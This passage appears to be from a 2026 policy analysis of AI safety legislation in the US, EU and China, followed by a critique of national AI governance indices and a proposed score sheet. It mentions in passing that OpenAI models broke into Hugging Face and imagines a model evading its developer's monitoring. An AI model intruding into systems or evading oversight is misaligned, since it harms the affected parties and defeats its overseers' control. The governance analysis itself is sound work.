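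On 29 September, only 19 days after the report of momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, the Democrats Mark Warner and Brian Schatz tried to pass their bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected. His objection shows that the bill lacked unanimous support, but not how many of the other 99 senators would have voted for it.

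#### Reasons for and against

Supporters argued that companies could not be trusted to restrain themselves. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Schatz asking whether companies heading for record-breaking stock-market listings would put safety ahead of their share price. Warner said his bill was as "pared down as possible". Josh Hawley, a Republican, also wanted mandatory testing. He thought a law would ensure that the government continued the testing it was already doing informally.

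Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for independent judges, a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws, and slower deliberation. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make America "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

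People who wanted federal rules disagreed about whether those rules should override state law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The advocacy group ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. A senator could therefore be strongly committed to AI safety and still vote against the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft.

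Washington lacked political will in September by Post, Raile and Raile's definition, even though few of the senators involved denied the danger. The main negotiators disagreed about the solution, including who should test the models, and the president, who can veto a bill, disputed the danger. More alarm might change the president's mind, but it would not settle the disagreement over testing.

#### Since the elections

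The Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They plan bills on independent testing, liability and electricity costs, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). But the new Congress doesn't convene until January. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described bills on subjects from copyright to shutdown switches as pending.

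AI safety has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and should consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella (2026)). Schumer had named consumers' energy bills as one of his priorities. These promises show that candidates see an advantage in supporting AI safety, but candidates can make them without giving anything up.

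Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and eleven to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Risking a delay to one of those bills to keep the AI rules in would be much better evidence of commitment than creating a new caucus or committee.

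Investors may have taken the Democrats' plans seriously. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the elections, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development. But they also worried that spending on data centres would not pay off, so the fall is an unreliable measure of how strict they expected the rules to be.

### The same signs in Europe and China

The European case here is the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. The Chinese case is the voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

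| Sign | United States (federal) | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None yet from the Senate proposals, since none has become law | About 38 safety staff; 38 more posts proposed | A state think tank tests for some dangerous abilities |
| Costs to domestic firms | Mostly voluntary commitments | Binding duties, though American firms bear much of the cost | None from the framework |
| Action against a national champion | Export controls on Anthropic for 18 days | No known penalty against Mistral | None known over catastrophic risk |
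| Survival | Trump revoked Biden's reporting order but kept the testing body under a new name | The duties outlasted the 2024 European elections and the 2026 amendments | No change of leader to test it |

The American government has taken the most forceful action against a national champion. This would normally be strong evidence of political will, but the Pentagon was fighting the same company in court at the time. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators called the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The episode shows that the government is willing to hurt an AI company, but it is weaker evidence that the government would do so again for safety.

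The best evidence of the EU's political will dates from 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the most general AI models, partly to protect European start-ups. EU legislators adopted the rules anyway. Pressing OpenAI for documents is a weaker sign because the burden falls on a foreign company, though American trade threats make even that somewhat risky. An order against Mistral, a French company that came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, would be stronger evidence.

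China has shown that it can impose large costs on its leading technology companies, but it has not yet visibly done so over catastrophic AI risk. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, and in April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Officials eased this campaign as the economy slowed. China's leadership has not changed since 2012, so an assessor could look at whether a measure survives an economic slowdown rather than a change of leadership. The framework's survival would prove little, because it has imposed no burden on companies that they might lobby to remove.

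### Competition between states

Johnson's argument about China reflects a real incentive. Suppose two rival countries are each considering strict safety rules. Each country that adopts them lowers the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one percentage point. A catastrophe would cost each country $50 trillion, so every adoption saves each of them an expected $500 billion. But a country that adopts the rules alone also loses $700 billion in business and influence to its rival.

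| | Rival adopts the rules | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Country adopts the rules** | Gains $1,000 billion | Loses $200 billion |
| **Country doesn't** | Gains $1,200 billion | Gains nothing |

Each country is $200 billion better off without the rules, whatever its rival does. But if both go without them, they gain nothing, when each could have gained $1,000 billion if both had adopted them. Competition can therefore weaken political will even among leaders who take the danger seriously.

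The result depends on the numbers, though. If leaders believed their own rules would cut the risk by more than 1.4 percentage points, adopting them would be worthwhile even if the rival did nothing. The same is true if falling behind costs less than $500 billion, and for some rules it probably costs far less. Reporting an incident within 30 days hardly slows a developer down. A 45-day review matters more, since the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 1.3-fold in 45 days at the pace METR measured in November. But if every release waited 45 days, the delay would not accumulate, and developers could keep training new models in the meantime.

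Politicians may also cite China as a convenient reason to oppose rules they already dislike. Trump's "hoax" post claimed that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. That is doubtful as a description of Chinese policy, since China has binding rules on chatbots and content, but American legislators respond to what they believe about China.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that competition is a constraint but draws a different conclusion. Newsweek reports that he thinks a joint pause with China is unlikely and therefore wants strong regulation in democracies, combined with chip export controls, better lab security and action against distillation, so that democracies can slow down without falling behind. This could work while the American lead lasts, but China might respond to the export controls by investing more in its own chips,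 and it might become less willing to agree to a joint pause.

### How long does alarm last?

Alarming events can strengthen political will by raising leaders' estimates of the risk. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Solender writes that cross-party cooperation in Congress now returns mostly during crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

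The gun law is the clearest case, because Congress passed it in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. But a similar massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 led to no such law. Four months later, 54 senators voted to extend background checks, six short of the 60 needed. Alarm can help pass a proposal that already has almost enough support, but it can't replace a coalition that doesn't exist.

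In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how the public often discovers a problem with alarm, then realises how much solving it would cost, and gradually loses interest. The Senate talks roughly fit this pattern. Momentum faded within three weeks, once negotiators had to settle who would test models and which state laws to override. An actual disaster may hold attention for longer. Japan's parliament replaced its nuclear regulators 15 months after the Fukushima accident. With so few cases, nobody can say how long a government usually has before attention fades.

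The public remained concerned about AI after the talks ended. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of voters in the midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combines catastrophic risk with the price of electricity, and a politician could satisfy many of these voters by opposing a local data centre. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but respondents did not have to give anything up for them. A poll that asked whether they would accept slower medical research or lower pension returns would measure political will better.

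Some politicians expect a disaster to create the political will. Mills thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and Schatz said in September that senators should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" occurred before the elections. Schatz also told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants rules before something "horrifying" happens. If a catastrophe is irreversible, rules passed in response to it come too late. Legislators can reduce this problem by drafting and negotiating a bill in quiet periods, so that a near miss is enough to pass it.

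### Do democracies or centralised states act better?

A centralised state can act faster because no court, opposition party or upper house has to agree. In January 2020 China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, almost overnight. Its leaders could presumably stop a training run just as quickly.

But leaders can act only on what they know, and officials who fear punishment tend to hide bad news. Three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan police had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, where a free press reports hunger early and governments that face elections have to respond. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated harvests, so the government overestimated how much grain it had.

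Some statistical evidence supports the democratic side. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths. Democracies also tend to be richer and better run, so the effect of elections and free speech is hard to isolate. In addition, people affected by famines and earthquakes can see them and complain or vote, whereas only a few employees may see that a model has started to evade its developer's monitoring.

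The record for AI is anecdotal. Most public knowledge of the 2026 agent incidents came from victims, journalists, outside researchers and the companies themselves, and the best-known cases all involved American developers. Chinese developers may have had fewer such incidents or may have disclosed fewer, and outsiders can't tell which. The reported incidents still did not lead Congress to pass a law.

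Democratic governments also keep secrets. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead an AI policy group, criticize Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI in private. The Trump administration has withheld its framework for reviewing frontier models. A democracy benefits from free reporting only if someone outside the government and the AI companies can find out what is happening.

Democracies tend to lose time passing laws, while centralised states tend to lose it finding out that something is wrong. Which type of state should do better depends on which delay is longer. The democratic delay seems easier to reduce, because a legislature can authorise emergency action in advance and let judges review it later. A centralised state could promise not to punish engineers who report failures, but the engineers would have little reason to believe it while officials could still break the promise.

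## How should a state be scored?

A single score for how well each state governs AI would make states easier to compare. Several research groups have published such scores, or methods for producing them, but nobody has tested any of them against outcomes. The two that rank countries also give very different results. China ranks first out of 40 countries in one and 42nd out of 135 in the other.

### Four instruments

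*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether governments protect people's rights as AI spreads, and gave the average country about 35 points out of 100. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle that governance should match a country's level of AI development. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready countries are for the risks of frontier AI in particular. Prabhakar and colleagues designed a scoring method but have not yet applied it to any country's full set of policies.

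| Instrument | Who produced it | What it covers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa, with mainly Canadian and British public money | 135 countries, 38 indicators | A score out of 100 and a ranking |
| AGILE Index 2025 | Research institutes in Beijing, with Chinese public money | 40 countries, 43 indicators | A score and a ranking |
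| Readiness assessment, November 2026 | A World Internet Conference programme led from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge | 24 countries, 22 indicators | A grade for each indicator, with no total |
| Evaluation framework, August 2026 | Researchers at two American universities and one Indian one | 25 criteria, designed around eight jurisdictions | A method, with no scores yet |

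Yi Zeng leads the AGILE team and also co-leads the World Internet Conference programme, so those two instruments are not independent. Chinese public money paid for the index that ranked China first, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the readiness assessment. British public money helped pay for the responsible AI index, in which Britain came seventh. These ties are a good reason to look at the indicators behind a ranking before relying on it, though they don't show that anyone adjusted a result.

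### What the scores reward

The responsible AI index says little about catastrophe because it gives the subject little weight. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, set out the arithmetic. The index has five equally weighted dimensions. Within each, government policy counts for 60 per cent, civil society for 10 per cent and background conditions for 30 per cent. Policy on AI safety and security is one of four policy indicators in its dimension, and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources is one of two background conditions in another. Their weights in the total are:

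- Safety and security policy: 1/5 × 0.6 × 1/4 = 3 per cent
- Low-carbon electricity: 1/5 × 0.3 × 1/2 = 3 per cent

A country can therefore raise its score as much with hydroelectric dams as with its whole policy on AI safety and security. When the index's statistical reviewers left out one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changed the rankings most. Giving low-carbon electricity this much weight is reasonable in an index about rights and sustainability, but it makes the total score a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

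The index also gives fairly little credit for enforcement. A country can earn up to 22 points on each policy topic, of which 16 are for its official documents and six for government initiatives. For some kinds of document, a binding text earns only one point more than a non-binding one. Each initiative earns two points, whatever its type, so three training workshops count for more than one independent oversight body. Adams and colleagues found training courses or workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in 28.

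A different problem with the AGILE Index is that a country can raise its score by building more AI, because one of the index's four parts measures AI development, including research, infrastructure and industry. Another part, called "effectiveness", includes public trust in AI, women's share of AI researchers and how many models and datasets a country shares openly. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so an assessor of catastrophic risk might sometimes subtract points for openly shared models where this index adds them.

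Zeng and colleagues do record some relevant changes. The United States fell from first place to second mainly because its approach to AI legislation became more lenient, and they cite Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order as an example. China took first place with what they call more consistent policies. But consistent policies don't necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe, and most of China's binding rules concern content. They also published a separate edition on AI safety in 2025, so the general ranking should not be read as their judgment of which country is best prepared for a catastrophe.

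### The readiness assessment

Qiao and colleagues come closest to measuring what matters for catastrophe. They asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped the questions into 22 indicators, and graded each indicator S (the best), A, B, C or D. They describe a country with an S or an A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with an S or an A |
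|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review afterwards | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
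| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Most of these countries can write a standard, but few have shown that they can restrict a system. "Controlling deployment" includes requiring approval or safeguards before a system goes into use and being able to suspend it afterwards. To earn an S or an A, a country must have arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system, and its authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. About five of the 24 countries met both requirements.

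Even that figure probably overstates how many could stop a dangerous frontier model, because the assessment counts decisions by privacy, consumer and competition authorities. It would count an order like the one Italy's privacy regulator issued in January 2025, which blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over its handling of personal data. Such an order shows that officials can restrict a public service, but not that they could recognise a model able to help with a biological weapon or stop a company from using it in-house.

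The standard can also be too strict. A country whose developers have always withdrawn faulty models voluntarily may never have needed to order a suspension, so it could not earn an A. An assessor could accept a realistic rehearsal instead, as long as officials and companies carried out the steps and recorded how long they took.

The assessment has other gaps. A country can earn the best grade for incident reporting without covering near misses. None of the 130 questions is specifically about whether developers must protect their model weights from theft, and the assessment leaves out military uses of AI. Its data end on 31 August 2026. The evidence in the responsible AI index is older, ending on 30 September 2025, long before the European Commission could fine a developer of general-purpose models.

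### From a legal text to a number

Prabhakar and colleagues explain most clearly how to turn a law into a score. An assessor first lists all of a jurisdiction's relevant official documents and fixes a cut-off date, so that nobody can add a favourable document after seeing a bad result. Each detailed question then gets a score from 1 to 5:

1. **Absent:** a proper search finds no relevant provision.
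2. **Minimal or vague:** the documents acknowledge the issue but make no specific commitment and name nobody responsible.
3. **Basic or partial:** there is a concrete provision, but its scope or authority is incomplete.
4. **Substantial and clear:** the provisions cover the main points and explain how they work.
5. **Comprehensive and specified:** the documents also set out in detail who must act and how, with enforcement where the question calls for it.

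A separate scale covers legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 on it, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would score 2. The framework gives only these scores, and they don't measure how well anyone enforces the laws.

The assessor averages the answers into 25 criteria and the criteria into five categories. The total is a weighted sum of the category scores:

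S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Here *s* is a category's score and *w* is its weight. The five weights add up to 1, and each is 0.2 by default. Two invented states show how much a state's score depends on the weights.

| Category | State A | State B | Equal weights | Weights for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
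| Comprehensiveness and scope | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| User rights and protection | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **3.8** | **3.2** | | |
| **Total with weights for catastrophe** | **2.6** | **3.9** | | |

With equal weights, State A wins because it protects users well and supports innovation. With the second set, State A's total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.6, and State B wins comfortably. A much smaller adjustment can also change the order. If the other four categories keep equal weights, State B moves ahead once safety counts for more than about 38 per cent of the total.

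User rights can be important and still get a weight of zero, because the score is meant to measure something else. But an assessor who can choose any weights can also choose which state comes first. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore want assessors to declare and justify custom weights before scoring begins, and to publish the equally weighted result as well.

The numbers also look more exact than they are. The step from 1 to 2 may matter much more than the step from 4 to 5, yet a weighted sum treats them as equal. Such choices affect real rankings. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the responsible AI index with different scaling methods and weights. Even after they excluded the methods that changed the results most and each country's most extreme ranks, China's position ranged from 40th to 72nd and South Africa's from 48th to 79th.

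### When an average misleads

A more basic problem is that an average, whatever its weights, lets a strong step make up for a failed one. When a state tries to halt a dangerous model, for example, a single failed step leaves the model running. The table gives two invented states' chances of success at four of the steps, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

| | Detect | Have authority | Decide | Reach the computers | Average | All four succeed |
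|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7% |
| State D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13% |

State C has the higher average but only about half the chance of stopping the model, because the chances multiply (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073). The assumption about earlier steps matters when choosing the numbers, because officials who have just seen proof of a danger may be much more willing to act than usual. The chance for the third step should be an estimate of how likely they are to act after seeing that proof.

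Multiplying the chances also shows that State C should put its effort into reaching the computers. Doubling its chance of doing so to 0.2 would double its overall chance to about 15 per cent, while perfecting its detection would raise the overall chance only from 7 to 8 per cent.

A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises weak steps more heavily. It gives State C 0.52 and State D 0.60, which is the right order. Adeleke and colleagues tried geometric averages on the responsible AI index and found that this changed the rankings more than any other choice, largely because so many countries scored zero on something. They kept the ordinary average, which makes sense for describing a young field where most countries have only begun. But those zeros may be the most important results for preventing a catastrophe.

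Some measures are backups for each other rather than links in a chain, and then the strongest one matters most. Suppose a developer and a whistleblower might each independently report an incident to officials. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, officials hear of it 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.9). If both chances are 0.5, the average is the same but officials hear of it only 75 per cent of the time. An assessor therefore has to work out whether measures are links or backups before combining their scores.

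Qiao and colleagues avoid some of these problems by setting particular conditions for each grade. Deployment control has six yes-or-no questions. A country with five yes answers gets a B if it has never restricted a system, although a simple count would give it 83 per cent. A country with only three gets an A if those three are for an approval requirement, arrangements for suspension and a case in which the authorities acted.

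### Missing evidence and secrecy

A failed search can mean that a safeguard doesn't exist, that the assessor couldn't find it or read the language, or that the government keeps it secret. Qiao and colleagues record all of these as "no", but warn that missing evidence doesn't prove a measure is absent. Prabhakar and colleagues give a score of 1 only when a proper search supports concluding that a provision is absent. Otherwise they mark the question "not scorable", leave it out of the average and report how much of the scorecard they could complete.

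Leaving questions out is fairer to countries that publish little, but it can reward secrecy. Suppose a state would score 4, 4, 4 and 1 on four questions, for an average of 3.25. If it classifies the weak programme, the assessor drops the last question and the average rises to 4. Scoring every secret programme as a 1 would be unfair to states whose secret programmes are good. It is better to report a range. If the fourth score could be anything from 1 to 5, the state's average lies between 3.25 and 4.25, and readers can see how much the missing score matters.

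Openness can also lower a country's score. The responsible AI index cuts a country's total by 4 to 10 per cent if researchers find credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries, including Canada, the Netherlands and Uruguay, but not in Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed states. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more transparent countries may suffer from this detection bias. To avoid it, a score for catastrophic risk should deduct points only for incidents that officials missed or failed to act on.

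When a government must keep material secret, it can usually still let a court, an auditor or a legislative committee examine it and publish a short confirmation. The United States could do this for its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. Until it does, an assessor should mark the framework's effects as unknown.

### Where to put leverage

The AGILE Index includes a country's AI industry in its score, while Prabhakar and colleagues describe national capability separately from the score. Separate reporting is better for catastrophic risk because a large AI industry gives a state both more leverage and more danger to control, and adding points for it would confuse the two.

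Leaving leverage out of the score would also mislead, because a large state with weaker rules can prevent more harm than a small state that governs better. Suppose a small state's rules would remove 80 per cent of the danger from the developers they reach, but those developers account for only 5 per cent of the worldwide danger. The rules would cut the total by 4 per cent. If a large state's rules would remove only 30 per cent of the danger from the developers they reach, but those developers account for 60 per cent of the worldwide danger, they would cut the total by 18 per cent.

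In a foreword to the responsible AI index, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, similarly argues that poorer countries' rules often stay non-binding because these countries lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on, not because they lack imagination or legal skill. A low score for binding rules may therefore reflect a country's position in the market more than its government's intentions.

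Leverage also affects who should get credit for a law. Adams and colleagues traced 51 of the 76 newly enforceable protections in their index to the EU's AI Act. They counted the Act for each of the 21 EU countries they assessed, which makes sense if the question is what protects people in a given country, such as Estonia. But the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, so for frontier AI an assessor should score the EU once instead of crediting each member separately.

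### A one-page score sheet

For each of the seven criteria in the sheet below, an assessor marks two indicators, one for what exists on paper and one for what happens in practice. Each mark is "yes", "partly", "no" or "unknown", with evidence cited, and the sheet has no total. The last column describes findings that should lower a mark even if the state appears to meet the indicator. On the power to halt, for example, the EU would get "partly" on paper, because the Commission can withdraw a model from the market but has no clear power to stop a training run abroad. In practice, the EU would get "no" unless it had halted a model or rehearsed doing so.

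Two people should fill in the sheet separately before comparing answers, and keep their original marks. If they often disagree, the indicators need clearer wording. Each sheet also needs a cut-off date, because a new law or the departure of a few specialists could change several marks.

Above the table, the assessor should note the state's leverage: which frontier developers it hosts, roughly what share of the world's AI computing power is on its territory, and whether foreign developers have changed a model to keep access to its market. Below the table, the assessor should name the lowest mark on each of the three routes to catastrophe: misuse, theft or spread, and loss of control.

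Dated sheets would also allow a first test of whether the scores predict anything. Researchers could check whether states with better marks in one year learned of incidents sooner, or got dangerous flaws fixed faster, in the next. These outcomes are only proxies for fewer catastrophes, but they happen often enough to study. Even a plausible score needs such a test. The Global Health Security Index, for example, predicted little about how similar countries would fare in the pandemic.

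| Criterion | Indicator on paper | Indicator in practice | Evidence that would lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | A law requires frontier developers to reduce catastrophic risk, including from models they use only in-house | A developer has changed or delayed a model because of the law | Developers can weaken the standard themselves, or a serious incident falls outside the law |
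| Enforcement capacity | A regulator can inspect models and impose fines large enough to deter | The regulator has found and corrected a violation that the company had not disclosed | Technical posts stay empty, or officials leave known violations unpunished |
| Pre-deployment testing | A law requires independent tests before release and risky in-house use, and says what follows a bad result | A government test has led a developer to strengthen safeguards before release | A developer releases a model unchanged after a bad result, or testers examine a much weaker version |
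| Security at AI labs | A binding standard says which attackers a lab must be able to withstand | Independent experts with inside access have tried to steal weights and confirmed that the lab fixed the faults they found | Someone steals weights, or the rating rests on the company's word |
| Transparency | Developers must report serious failures and near misses within days, including those involving unreleased models | Officials have learned of an incident before the public did and warned others at risk | Officials learn of incidents from victims or journalists, or receive reports and do nothing |
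| Power to halt | A law lets officials stop a training run, a release or continued use, subject to prompt court review | Officials have halted a model for safety reasons, or rehearsed it with developers and data centres and timed the result | Copies keep running after an order, or officials use the power to punish a critic |
| Political will | The regular budget pays for safety staff and testing for several years | The government has imposed a real cost on a leading domestic developer for safety reasons | Leaders drop the measures after an election or a downturn, or exempt domestic companies |
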